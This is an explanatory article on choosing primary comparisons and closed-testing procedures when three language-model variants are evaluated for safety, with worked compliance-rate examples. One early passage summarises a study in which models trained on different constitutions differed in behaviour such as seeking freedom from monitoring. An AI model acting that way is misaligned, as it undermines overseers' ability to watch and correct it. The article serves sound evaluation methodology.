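# Choosing primary comparisons in advance when three model variants are tested for safety

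## Three model variants and the problem of several comparisons

In a safety evaluation, a developer or outside evaluator gives a language model a set of prompts, tasks or scenarios (items) and scores each response for some unwanted behaviour. The resulting score, such as the share of harmful requests the model complies with, is a safety measure. Evaluators often run the same evaluation on several model variants (versions that differ in training, safeguards or release date), and three is a common number. Three variants form three pairs, so comparing them all gives an evaluator three chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Statisticians developed ways to limit that risk decades ago. With exactly three variants, these methods make real differences only slightly harder to detect, provided the evaluator decides which comparisons matter most before seeing any results.

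A developer preparing a release typically has the previous release, the new model, and the new model with added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a case. The two have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The older Mythos 5 is the third variant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the arrangement continued with version 5.2 two months later. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 shows what changed between generations, while comparing Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1 isolates the effect of the safeguards. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5.1 mixes the two effects.

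Researchers who study training methods tend to compare a different set of three, a control and two versions trained differently. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) started from "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without any safety training. They trained copies on different "constitutions", sets of written principles that an AI model uses to criticise and rewrite responses, which then become training material. One constitution describes an Aristotelian virtuous agent with its own projects and self-worth. Another describes a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans. A generic "helpful and harmless" constitution served as a further baseline. The subordinate versions showed the least behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking freedom from monitoring, but they were the worst of the constitution-trained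 models at resisting ordinary misuse. The ranking therefore depends on the safety measure, and using two measures turns three comparisons into six.

### From compliance rates to p-values

In an invented example, an evaluator has a large pool of harmful prompts. For each variant, the evaluator draws a separate random sample of 500 prompts and collects one response, or generation, per prompt.

| Model variant | Prompts | Complied | Compliance rate |
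|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous release | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 2. New model | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| 3. New model with added safeguards | 500 | 45 | 9% |

The new model looks four percentage points worse than its predecessor. But the 500 prompts are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. For variants 1 and 2, the null hypothesis is that they would comply at the same rate over the whole pool of prompts. This pairwise hypothesis is labeled H12, and those for the other pairs are H13 and H23. The global hypothesis, H123, is that all three variants have the same rate.

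A p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one in the data would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If variants 1 and 2 both complied with 10% of the pool, two draws of 500 prompts would differ by four points or more in either direction about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value for H12 is 0.035. A standard test for two proportions gives 0.12 for H23 and 0.57 for H13. None of these p-values is the probability that two variants are equal, though people often read them that way.

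The evaluator rejects a null hypothesis when its p-value falls below a significance level fixed in advance, by convention 5%. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and the significance level is the chance of this happening in a single test when the null hypothesis is true. The opposite mistake is a missed difference, where the variants differ but the test fails to show it. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. If the true rates are 8% and 12%, a test at the 5% level has a power of about 56% with 500 prompts per variant and about 85% with 1,000.

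In the table, the evaluator rejects H12 but not the other two hypotheses. The obvious headline is that the new model complies with more harmful requests than the old one.

### Why three tests at 5% give more than 5%

Suppose all three variants have the same compliance rate, so any significant difference is a false positive. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference. If the tests were independent, the chance of all three being correct would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, leaving a 14.3% chance of at least one false positive.

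The three pairwise comparisons are not independent, because each variant's data enter two of them. If variant 2 happens to draw an unlucky set of prompts, it will look worse against both variant 1 and variant 3. False positives therefore tend to occur together. Their average number per evaluation is the same as it would be with independent comparisons (three tests at 5% make 0.15), but they are concentrated in fewer evaluations, so the chance of having at least one is lower.

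With equal samples and a known variance, at least one pair of variants differs significantly exactly when the gap between the highest and lowest rates exceeds 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors of a single rate. For three draws from the same normal distribution, the probability of such a gap is 12.2%. An evaluation with hundreds of items per variant comes close to this case. Goeman and Solari (2021), in *Comparing Three Groups*, give 13% for ten observations per group when the global hypothesis is tested alongside the three pairwise ones.

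The same thing happens with more models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 runs, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. In real results from six models of similar ability on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Mandujano Reyes found significant differences between five of the fifteen pairs without correction and three with it.

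The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of hypotheses. The evaluator chooses which hypotheses belong to the family, which here consists of the three pairwise hypotheses and the global one. Goeman and Solari insist on controlling the familywise error rate in the strong sense, which means keeping it below the chosen level whatever the variants' true rates are, not only when they are all equal.

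Frane (2019), in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*, lists the few situations to guard against with three variants and one safety measure. If all three variants are equal, there are three opportunities for a false positive. If two are equal and the third differs, only one pairwise comparison can produce a false positive, and testing it at the 5% level carries a 5% risk. If all three differ, a false positive is impossible. A fourth variant complicates this, since three variants can then be equal while the fourth differs. A second safety measure also complicates it. If the three variants were equal on two unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false positive among the six pairwise tests would be about 23%.

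Whether 12% is worrying depends on how the results are reported. Readers can allow for the number of comparisons if they see all three with equal prominence, but not if they see only the headline. Goeman and Solari argue that familywise control is necessary when authors emphasise some results over others in a title, abstract or discussion, because surprising findings get the emphasis and false findings are often surprising.

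Model releases involve a lot of this kind of selection. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic highlights an improvement over Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, along with regressions on surveillance and influence operations. It describes a slightly lower election-integrity score as within the margin of error. Any summary has to be selective, but a margin of error for one comparison doesn't account for how many others could have been selected. Comparisons left out of the write-up still need to be counted. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all 36 pairs among nine models, although its discussion concentrates on the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking.

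### The case against adjusting

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the invented table, it raises the p-value for H12 from 0.035 to 0.105, so the headline result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The correction also reduces power. If the true rates are 8% and 12%, the chance of detecting the difference with 500 prompts per variant falls from 56% to about 39%.

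The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman thought this was a bad trade-off. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), he argued that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for any finding. The world has regularities, so many of the differences scientists find are real, and every adjustment discards some of them. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, Rothman (2014) adds that it is absurd to trade false positives for missed differences without estimating how common and how serious each is. Adjustment might suit experiments on psychic phenomena, where scepticism is in order, but it is harder to defend for the physiological effects of drugs, where one expects real associations.

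Model variants are probably closer to the drugs. Two models trained on opposed constitutions will almost certainly differ by some amount, and missing a real rise in harmful compliance can do more harm than a false alarm. But Rothman's premise doesn't remove the problem, because the true difference between a model and its minor update may be tiny on many measures. A significant result would then greatly exaggerate the difference, and would point in the wrong direction nearly half the time. A more efficient adjustment method can also address the complaint about power. Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, object that critics equate adjustment with Bonferroni's method, which is often inefficient. For three groups, closed testing (which rejects a pairwise hypothesis only if it also rejects the global one) recovers some of the power that Bonferroni's method loses.

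A different objection is that it is illogical for the answer to one comparison to depend on whether the evaluator ran the others, since each comparison answers its own question. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* treats this dependence as the method's main weakness. Rubin (2024) makes the argument most carefully in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*. Running more tests raises the probability that at least one result in the set is a false positive, but it does not change the probability that any particular one is. Adjustment is therefore necessary for a joint claim that a single significant result would be enough to support, such as "there is a difference somewhere among these variants". A researcher who makes separate claims about H12, H13 and H23 needs no adjustment for any of them, and for Rubin this would hold even with millions of tests.

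Rubin is right about the arithmetic, but the wording alone often doesn't show which kind of claim an evaluator is making. Suppose the evaluator in the example set out to compare the new model with the previous release and would have reported that comparison whatever the result. The risk of a false positive is 5%, and the claim needs no adjustment. Now suppose the evaluator ran all three comparisons and based the headline on whichever one was significant. The headline has the same wording, but it depended on at least one test succeeding, and if the variants are all equal, such a headline appears in 12% of evaluations. Bender and Lange take a similar view, holding that adjustment is necessary when the results of several tests feed one final conclusion or decision. A decision to hold back a release if any comparison looks bad would qualify.

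Procedures with strong control, including Bonferroni's, allow a statement about each hypothesis, not only the conclusion that there is a difference somewhere. Some critics have compared adjustment to a doctor who orders twenty laboratory tests and tells the patient only that some are abnormal. Frane points out in reply that this describes a single global test.

Nobody can derive from the mathematics which comparisons belong to the same family. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give the example of a cancer drug study with ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, belongs to an index of how well patients function, and it becomes 0.07 after correction for ten tests. If the researchers had declared that index their primary interest beforehand, 0.007 would have needed no correction. If they instead shared only the index data with another team that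 was already working on it, that team could apparently claim significance on the same numbers. Pawitan and Sjölander accept that intention matters here, as it does in clinical trials, where regulators have researchers fix the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. They also observe that scientists can live with provisional results more easily than the public, which does not like to be misled by false positives. Both scientists and the public read published safety evaluations, which is a reason to lean towards the stricter practice for headline results.

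The stricter practice makes sense only for confirmatory analysis, in which the evaluator tests hypotheses fixed before seeing the data and means to base a decision on the results. Exploratory analysis looks for patterns without a key hypothesis chosen in advance. Bender and Lange would leave exploratory p-values unadjusted, because no correction can make it fair to test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. They ask authors to label such results as exploratory and test them again in a new study. Some language-model research already separates exploratory results in this way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which examines how models change their answers when users push back, limits its confirmatory claims to the four models named in a preregistered plan and treats results for models added later as exploratory. *Cited but Not Consulted*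 (2026), an audit of legal reasoning in six models, presents uncorrected p-values for all fifteen pairs of models on each of two sets of court cases and labels them exploratory. Seven of the thirty p-values are below 0.05, and one remains so after a Bonferroni correction within its set.

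## Deciding which comparisons are primary

Three variants allow more analyses than the three pairwise comparisons. In *Reporting of multi-arm parallel group randomized trials*, Juszczak, Altman and colleagues (2019) extended the standard reporting guideline for clinical trials to trials with three or more groups. They count eight possible analyses of a three-group trial, of which most trials use two or three. They want researchers to name the primary comparisons in advance, and say a group belongs in a trial only if it contributes to at least one planned comparison. This rule also suits safety tests of models, so an evaluator who can't say which comparison needs the third variant should leave it out and test the other two at the ordinary 5% level.

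A comparison is primary if it is central to the question, and secondary if it becomes interesting only as a follow-up. Goeman and Solari sort the choices for three groups into four scenarios, A to D, and match each with its own test procedure. All four procedures keep the familywise error rate at 5%, but they differ in which real differences they are most likely to detect.

### The four scenarios

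In scenario A the global hypothesis, H123, is primary, because any difference among the three variants would answer the question. Goeman and Solari give the example of a genetic study comparing people with the gene combinations AA, Aa and aa. If the outcome differs at all among these groups, the gene has an effect. Similarly, three variants of a language model could be trained on different numbers of examples of refusing harmful requests, for example none, 1,000 and 10,000. The evaluator asks whether the amount of refusal training affects compliance, and the developer uses the answer to decide whether to pursue this kind of training. After rejecting H123, the evaluator may write "compliance depends on the amount of refusal training".

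Juszczak and colleagues warn against declaring the best-looking group the winner from a global test alone, since the test doesn't examine whether that group beats the others. Follow-up tests can compare the pairs, but they are less likely to detect a particular difference than if the evaluator had tested that pair first. The global test also ignores the order of the doses, so a model of the trend is better if the developer mainly wants to know whether compliance falls steadily with more training.

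In scenario B, all three pairwise comparisons are primary. This suits variants with no natural order or baseline. Suppose a developer has trained three models on three different constitutions and will develop one of them further. The evaluator needs to find out which models differ in how often they comply, because knowing only that some difference exists would not help the developer choose. *Making all pairwise comparisons in multi-arm clinical trials without control treatment* (2024) recommends the same approach for trials whose question doesn't require a control group. The evaluator may report a difference for every pair whose null hypothesis the procedure rejects (for example, "model X complies less often than model Y"), but each comparison loses some power because none takes precedence.

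A ranking is also a claim about every pair in it. In the *evalci* ranking, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction. Mandujano Reyes's general recipe for language models is also close to scenario B. It consists of an overall test followed by adjusted pairwise comparisons, with no step for deciding whether some pairs matter more. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a developer deciding on a release usually knows more about what it needs to find out.

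Any two pairs among three variants share one variant, so an evaluator with two primary pairs always has a reference. This is scenario C, and the classic case is testing two new drugs against a placebo. An evaluator might compare each of two candidate safeguards, a classifier that screens requests and an extra round of refusal training, with the unprotected model. The evaluator tests whether either safeguard reduces compliance, and the developer will decide whether to adopt one. The evaluator may then claim that the classifier reduces compliance, that the training does, or that both do. The comparison between the two safeguards matters only once at least one of them has worked. If neither has, the evaluator can't claim a difference between them, however large it looks.

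Juszczak and colleagues report that many methodologists see no need to adjust for multiple comparisons when unrelated treatments share a control group, but that most would adjust when a company will claim an effect if any of several doses succeeds. By that standard, a developer who plans to announce "our safeguards work" if either one succeeds should adjust.

Scenario D has a single primary pair. In Goeman and Solari's example, researchers compare a high dose with a placebo and are interested in a low dose only if the high dose proves effective. A developer might likewise have a model with no refusal training, one with a full course, and one with a cheaper half-length course. The primary comparison is between the full course and no training, because it decides whether the developer adopts the method at all. The evaluator tests this pair first, at the full 5% level, and tests the other two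 pairs only if the first test rejects the null hypothesis (a single-pair gate). After that rejection, the evaluator may write "the full course reduces compliance". The primary comparison loses no power under this procedure, but if it shows no significant effect, even a striking result for the half-length course is exploratory.

This scheme leaves out a few sensible questions. An evaluator testing one classifier at two thresholds might pool the results and compare them with those of the unprotected model before asking whether the threshold matters. Juszczak and colleagues suggest this for trials in which two groups receive the same drug by different routes. Pooling makes less sense for a new model with and without safeguards, because no user receives the average of the two.

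### One trio under each scenario

In the invented example, variant 1 is the previous release, variant 2 is the new model and variant 3 is the new model with added safeguards. Any of the four scenarios can apply to these variants, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Primary hypotheses | Question | Decision | Sentence after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: H123 | Does compliance vary among the three at all? | Whether to publish a separate figure for each variant | "Compliance differs among the three variants." |
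| B: H12, H13, H23 | Which variants differ from which? | Which variant to give a customer who could have any of them | "Variant 2 complies more often than variant 1", and so on for each rejected pair |
| C: H12, H23 | Did the new training change compliance, and do the safeguards? | Whether to revise the training, the safeguards or both | "The new model complies more often than its predecessor", "the safeguards reduce compliance", or both |
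| D: H13 | Will the public get a model that complies more often, or less often, than the present one? | Whether to release | "The safeguarded new model complies more often than the previous release", or less often |
| D: H23 | Do the safeguards reduce compliance? | Whether to keep the safeguards | "The safeguards reduce compliance." |
| D: H12 | Did the new training change compliance? | Whether to reuse the training method | "The new model complies more often than its predecessor", or less often |

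Scenario D appears three times because each pair of variants is compared for a different purpose. H13 is primary for a release decision, since variant 3 would replace the variant 1 that the public now uses. H23 is primary for testing the safeguards, and H12 is primary for studying the new training. H13 can't replace either of these, because a worse model with good safeguards may score the same as its predecessor.

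Developers often want two of these answers at once. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model both with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Opus 5 given safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation. On a new election-integrity test with several turns of conversation, Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The safety instructions further improved its handling of harmful requests. An evaluator who planned to emphasise both comparisons would be in scenario C, and the reference would be Opus 5 without the instructions.

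In the invented example, only an evaluator who had made H12 the single primary hypothesis could report a significant difference. Only H12 had an unadjusted p-value below 0.05, so an evaluator who had chosen H13 or H23 instead would fail to reject it and stop. Under A, B and C, with the new model as the reference in C, the smallest adjusted p-value in each is between about 0.06 and 0.09.

### Choosing before the results are in

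Anyone who has seen those p-values knows which plan would give a significant result. Picking the pair with the largest observed gap is equivalent to testing all three pairs, which raises the risk of a false positive back to 12%. Goeman and Solari therefore insist that the choice be based on the subject matter, independently of the data. The same applies to choosing the scenario and, in scenario C, the reference.

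A good subject-matter argument for making a comparison primary offers little protection against choosing it for its result if the argument is made after the results are known. Each of the three pairs of variants has a reasonable case for being primary, so an evaluator can sincerely justify whichever one turns out significant. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which tests methods for detecting changes in the inputs to a safety classifier, corrected for eight highlighted comparisons but discloses that they were chosen after the main results were available. The correction therefore doesn't account for other comparisons the researchers might have highlighted if the results had been different.

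Choosing the primary comparison before a variant exists removes the temptation to choose it based on the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 existing models, then registered a protocol in March 2026 that reserved the confirmatory analysis for the first eligible model released afterwards. That model was Grok 4.20, and the next five were treated as exploratory. A developer can similarly name the primary pair while the new model is still in training.

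When choosing the primary comparisons, evaluators can draw on results for earlier models, a pilot on separate prompts and knowledge of how the variants differ in training, but not on the evaluation's own data. The plan should also identify the variants exactly. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires precise model identifiers and version checkpoints. Without them, "the new model" could mean any of several checkpoints, and an evaluator could still pick the one with the most convenient score.

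### When the largest expected difference is not the one of interest

Suppose a new classifier blocks nearly all harmful requests, so everyone expects a huge difference between variants 2 and 3. The evaluator may still care most about H12, because attackers sometimes get around classifiers and reach the underlying model. If H12 is the only primary hypothesis, the evaluator should test it first, however large the other difference is expected to be. But if the test does not reject H12, the classifier's effect remains formally unconfirmed, even if it is enormous.

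Goeman and Solari point out that a procedure that begins with the largest true difference can have good power, even for other comparisons. If both H12 and H23 are primary, the evaluator could test H23 first, because it is almost certain to be rejected, and then test H12 at the full 5% level. This order relies on knowledge from outside the data. If the classifier has less effect than expected, the evaluator may fail to reject H23 and so lose both claims. For evaluators unwilling to guess, Goeman and Solari's rule of thumb is to use the procedure that matches the scenario.

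Clinical researchers sometimes add a group to a trial because they are sure of its result. Juszczak and colleagues describe trials that compare a new drug with both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug fails to beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected an effective drug, so a disappointing result for the new drug is weak evidence against it. A "helpful-only" model can serve the same purpose in a safety evaluation. If the evaluation can't distinguish it from a model with full safety training, finding no difference between two ordinary releases provides little reassurance.

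### When the reference lies in the middle

Scenario C works best when the reference has the highest or lowest score. The two new variants may instead score on opposite sides of the reference, for instance if one new training method makes a model more cautious and the other makes it less cautious. The largest gap is then between the two new variants, and the first test in scenario C does not measure it.

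Goeman and Solari analyse a data set in which this happens. Researchers grew ten plants under standard conditions and ten under each of two enriched treatments. The average dried weights were 5.03 grams for the control, 4.66 for the first treatment and 5.53 for the second. The unadjusted p-value for the difference between the treatments was 0.004, but neither treatment differed significantly from the control. A researcher may therefore report that the treatments differ under scenarios A and B, but may not report any difference under scenario C with the control as reference, or under scenario D with the control and first treatment as the primary pair.

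An evaluator who thinks the reference might fall in the middle can keep the two primary comparisons and use the procedure from A or B. Goeman and Solari mention this as the one likely exception to their rule of thumb. The evaluator must also decide this in advance.

### When the parties would choose differently

A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the product its customers will receive, which favors H13. An outside evaluator may care more about whether the safeguards hold, which favors H23. Regulators can have reasons for either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lets developers skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged acceptable. One condition of this comparison with a predecessor is that the new model score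 no higher on capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The chapter also supports a comparison within one generation, by requiring developers to test their safeguards, including under attack, when the case for accepting a risk depends on them, and to give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Even the comparison with a predecessor is ambiguous. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states in its glossary that versions of a model can differ in their safeguards, and it uses "model" in such comparisons to mean a single version. The hypothesis is therefore H12 if the developer puts forward the unprotected version and H13 if it puts forward the protected one.

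Whoever chooses the primary comparisons also gains some control over the conclusions. Under scenario D, a developer could put a pair that is unlikely to show a difference first and so keep an unwelcome difference from counting as confirmed. In the invented example, putting H13 first leaves the new model's higher compliance rate exploratory. For this reason, an outside evaluator or regulator should probably have a say in the choice, and the developer should publish all three rates regardless of which comparisons pass the gate.

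Drug regulators have a partial solution. The ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for testing medicines, prefers that national authorities using the same trial agree on one primary outcome. Where they have good reasons to disagree, the company writes a single protocol with a section for each authority, and no adjustment for multiple testing is needed because each approval depends on a different outcome. An evaluation plan could similarly assign H13 to the release decision and H23 to the regulator's review of the safeguards, testing each at the 5% level. This works only if each party bases its decision on its own pair alone. If one body will weigh both results, or a press release will feature whichever is significant, the two hypotheses belong to one family and the evaluator needs scenario C. If all three pairs will be considered, scenario B is the right choice.

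### Questions that lead to a scenario

An evaluator can settle the choice by answering these questions in order, before collecting any data:

1. What decision or published claim will depend on the results, and does it need all three variants? If two are enough, compare those two and skip the scenarios.
2. Would it be enough to know that the variants differ somewhere? If so, choose A.
3. Would one pair answer the main question by itself, with the other pairs interesting only if that pair differs? If so, choose D and name the pair.
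4. Are exactly two pairs essential? If so, choose C, with the variant they share as the reference. If that variant might score between the other two, plan to use the procedure from A or B.
5. Are all three pairs essential, or do the people who share the decision disagree about which pair matters most? Choose B.

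## How closed testing works with three groups

The procedures for scenarios A to D are four versions of closed testing, a method that the statisticians Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. The evaluator first tests whether all three variants are equal, and compares the pairs only after rejecting that hypothesis. Every test uses the full 5% level, which is safe with three variants because any two equalities among three numbers imply the third. The second step can involve three uncorrected tests, which would carry a 12% risk of a false positive without the first step.

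### How many of the hypotheses can be true

Write μ1, μ2 and μ3 for the true values of a safety measure in the three variants. In this notation, the four null hypotheses are:

- H12: μ1 = μ2
- H13: μ1 = μ3
- H23: μ2 = μ3
- H123: μ1 = μ2 = μ3

If H12 and H13 are both true, then μ2 and μ3 each equal μ1, so they equal each other, and H23 and H123 are also true. The same argument works for any two of the four hypotheses. The number of true hypotheses can therefore only be 0 if all three variants differ, 1 if exactly two are equal, or 4 if all are equal.

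Goeman and Solari draw the three pairwise hypotheses as straight lines through the origin of a graph with μ1 − μ2 on one axis and μ1 − μ3 on the other. The lines meet only at the origin, where H123 is true. At every other point, at most one pairwise hypothesis is true.

### The two steps and the proof

One hypothesis implies another if the other is true whenever the first is. H123 implies each pairwise hypothesis, but no pairwise hypothesis implies another. In closed testing, an evaluator may reject a hypothesis only after also rejecting every hypothesis that implies it, each at level α (the significance level, here 5%). With three variants, this rule gives two steps:

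1. Test H123 at level α. If the test does not reject it, stop and claim no differences.
2. If the test rejects H123, test H12, H13 and H23, each at level α.

To prove that the familywise error rate is at most α, it is enough to check the three situations that Frane lists.

- **All three variants are equal.** Any rejection is a false positive. The evaluator can't reject a pairwise hypothesis without first rejecting H123, and the probability of that is at most α.
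- **Exactly two variants are equal, say 1 and 2.** H12 is the only true hypothesis, and its test rejects it with a probability of at most α.
- **All three variants differ.** A false positive is impossible.

The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, that the samples are equally large or that the data follow a normal distribution. Lachin, Bebu and colleagues (2019), in *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives*, give a general version in one line. Let T be the hypothesis that all the true null hypotheses hold together. An evaluator who follows the rule can't reject any true hypothesis without rejecting T, so

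Pr(at least one false positive) ≤ Pr(reject T) ≤ α.

Each test only has to be valid for its own hypothesis, meaning it rejects that hypothesis with probability at most α when the hypothesis is true. Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, adds that the choice of tests must not depend on the observed pattern of means.

In an earlier version of their paper, Goeman and Solari offer a more intuitive argument. An evaluator who has reached step 2 can assume that rejecting H123 was correct, because otherwise a false positive has already occurred and another one won't change the familywise error rate. If H123 is false, at most one pairwise hypothesis is true, so only one test can produce a false positive and the pairwise tests need no correction for multiple comparisons.

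Medical researchers use the procedure to compare proportions, which are much like compliance rates. *Strong Gametocytocidal Effect of Methylene Blue-Based Combination Therapy against Falciparum Malaria* reports a trial with three treatment groups. The researchers first compared all three with an exact chi-squared test, and planned to compare pairs at the same 5% level if that test was significant.

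### Why the shortcut fails with four variants

Suppose a developer adds a fourth variant that is far worse than the other three, which are all equal. The test of the hypothesis that all four are equal will almost certainly reject it, so this first step provides almost no protection against false positives. If the evaluator then tests every pair at 5%, the three hypotheses comparing the equal variants are true, and the risk of falsely rejecting at least one of them is back to 12%. The risk grows with more variants. *Multiple Comparisons*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1986 result by the statistician Anthony Hayter that the error rate of this shortcut can reach about 29% with six groups.

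Closed testing also works for four variants, but it needs intermediate tests. Shaffer explains that before rejecting H12, the evaluator must reject the hypothesis that all four are equal, the hypotheses H123 and H124, and the joint hypothesis that variant 1 equals variant 2 and variant 3 equals variant 4. Three variants have no such joint hypothesis to test, because any two equalities among them make all three equal. Goeman and Solari's code for a four-group example covers 14 hypotheses, compared with 4 for three groups, and ten groups would require 115,974. An evaluator who adds a variant late in a project therefore can't just add more pairwise comparisons to the two-step plan.

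This failure has hurt the shortcut's reputation. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed nearly the same two steps in 1935, calling them the "least significant difference". Shaffer's review lists Fisher's method among those that control the familywise error rate only when all groups are equal. That is true in general, but with three groups the method controls the rate whether or not all of them are equal. Frane suspects that many authors hesitate to recommend it for three groups because researchers have often misused it for more.

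### Four ways to test the global hypothesis

The evaluator can choose any valid test for step 1, and this is the only place where the four versions differ. In the simplest setting, the three groups are equally large and have a common variance. The standardised squared difference between variants 1 and 2 is

S12 = (m1 − m2)² / s²,

where m1 and m2 are the observed means and s² is the variance estimated from all three groups together. S13 and S23 are defined in the same way. Each version combines these quantities differently.

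| Version | Statistic for H123 | Scenario | Global p-value from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic closed testing | S12 + S13 + S23 | A | The p-value of an analysis of variance |
| Closed Tukey | The largest of S12, S13 and S23 | B | The smallest of the three Tukey-adjusted p-values |
| Closed Dunnett, reference 1 | The larger of S12 and S13 | C | The smaller of the two Dunnett-adjusted p-values |
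| Single-pair gate on H12 | S12 | D | The unadjusted p-value for H12 |

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the standard test of whether several means are equal. Tukey's method compares all pairs, using a threshold based on how large the biggest gap between means would be by chance. Dunnett's method does the same for comparisons with one reference group. Closed Dunnett has three versions, one for each possible reference, and the gate has three, one for each pair. In total, an evaluator has eight procedures to choose from.

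In a large sample, the versions have different thresholds for rejecting H123, measured here in standard errors of the difference between two variants. A gate on H12 opens if the difference between variants 1 and 2 reaches 1.96. Closed Dunnett requires at least one of its two differences to reach 2.21, and closed Tukey requires at least one of three to reach 2.34. In classic closed testing, the threshold for the largest difference depends on where the remaining variant lies. It is 2.45 if that variant is halfway between the two extremes and 2.12 if it coincides with one of them. After any version has rejected H123, the threshold for every pair is 1.96.

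The gate uses the test of H12 to test both H12 and the global hypothesis, H123. If all three variants are equal, then variants 1 and 2 are equal, so a test that falsely rejects H12 at most 5% of the time also falsely rejects H123 at most 5% of the time. Lachin and colleagues call a hypothesis used in this way a surrogate. The surrogate must be true whenever the original hypothesis is true, so that rejecting the surrogate justifies rejecting the original.

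An older theorem shows that every procedure that controls the familywise error rate either is a closed testing procedure or has a closed testing counterpart that rejects every hypothesis it rejects and sometimes more. *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (Goeman, Hemerik and Solari, 2019) extends this theorem. The evaluator therefore has no reason to look outside closed testing for a better procedure, and the main choice is which test of H123 to use.

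### Adjusted p-values

The calculation for each pair takes one line:

adjusted p = max(pairwise p, global p).

The evaluator can reject H12 at a given level only if the p-value for H12 and the global p-value are both at or below that level, so the lowest level at which H12 can be rejected is the larger of the two p-values. *Pairwise comparisons of three groups*, a short guide for medical researchers, gives this rule for classic closed testing. For categorical data, it recommends a chi-squared test of all three groups, followed by a chi-squared test of each pair.

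In the invented example, the unadjusted p-values are 0.035 for H12, 0.57 for H13 and 0.12 for H23. A chi-squared test of all three compliance rates gives a global p-value of 0.084. Classic closed testing therefore raises the adjusted p-value for H12 to 0.084, and the other two don't change. Closed Tukey gives 0.088 for H12, and closed Dunnett with the new model as the reference gives 0.064. A gate on H12 leaves the p-value for H12 at 0.035, while a gate on H13 raises all three adjusted p-values to 0.57.

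Tukey's and Dunnett's methods are widely available for comparing means, but most commercial software lacks them for other kinds of data. Goeman and Solari recommend a package for the statistical language R that can supply large-sample versions. An evaluator without that package can use classic closed testing in scenarios B and C, since this method needs only a valid test of all three groups.

### The plant-growth example

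Goeman and Solari's plant data show where the versions differ. The mean weights were 5.03 grams for the control (group 1), 4.66 grams for the first treatment (group 2) and 5.53 grams for the second treatment (group 3), with an estimated common variance of 0.389. The standardised squared difference is about 0.35 between the control and the first treatment (unadjusted p = 0.194), 0.63 between the control and the second treatment (p = 0.088), and 1.93 between the two treatments (p = 0.004).

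For classic closed testing, the three squared differences add up to 2.91. This corresponds to an ANOVA statistic of 4.85 and a global p-value of 0.016. Tukey's method gives adjusted p-values of 0.391, 0.198 and 0.012, so the global p-value for closed Tukey is 0.012. Dunnett's method, with the control as the reference, gives 0.323 and 0.153, so closed Dunnett uses 0.153. A gate on H12 uses 0.194. Taking the larger of the pairwise and global p-values each time gives these results:

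| Version | Global p | H12 | H13 | H23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic closed testing | 0.016 | 0.194 | 0.088 | **0.016** |
| Closed Tukey | 0.012 | 0.194 | 0.088 | **0.012** |
| Closed Dunnett, control as reference | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Single-pair gate on H12 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

All four methods use the same pairwise tests, but classic closed testing and closed Tukey reject H23, while closed Dunnett and the gate reject nothing. The control lies between the two treatments, so its differences from them are too small for closed Dunnett or the gate to proceed to H23. If a gate on H23 had been chosen in advance, the adjusted p-value for H23 would have been 0.004, the lowest possible.

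### How often each version finds real differences

Goeman and Solari measured the gain from closed testing by simulation. They generated normally distributed data with six observations per group and a standard deviation of 1, and set the true group means to patterns such as (2, 0, 1) or (2, 0, 2). These effects are fairly large, since a gap of 2 is about 3.5 standard errors. In the invented example, that would be six to seven percentage points of compliance.

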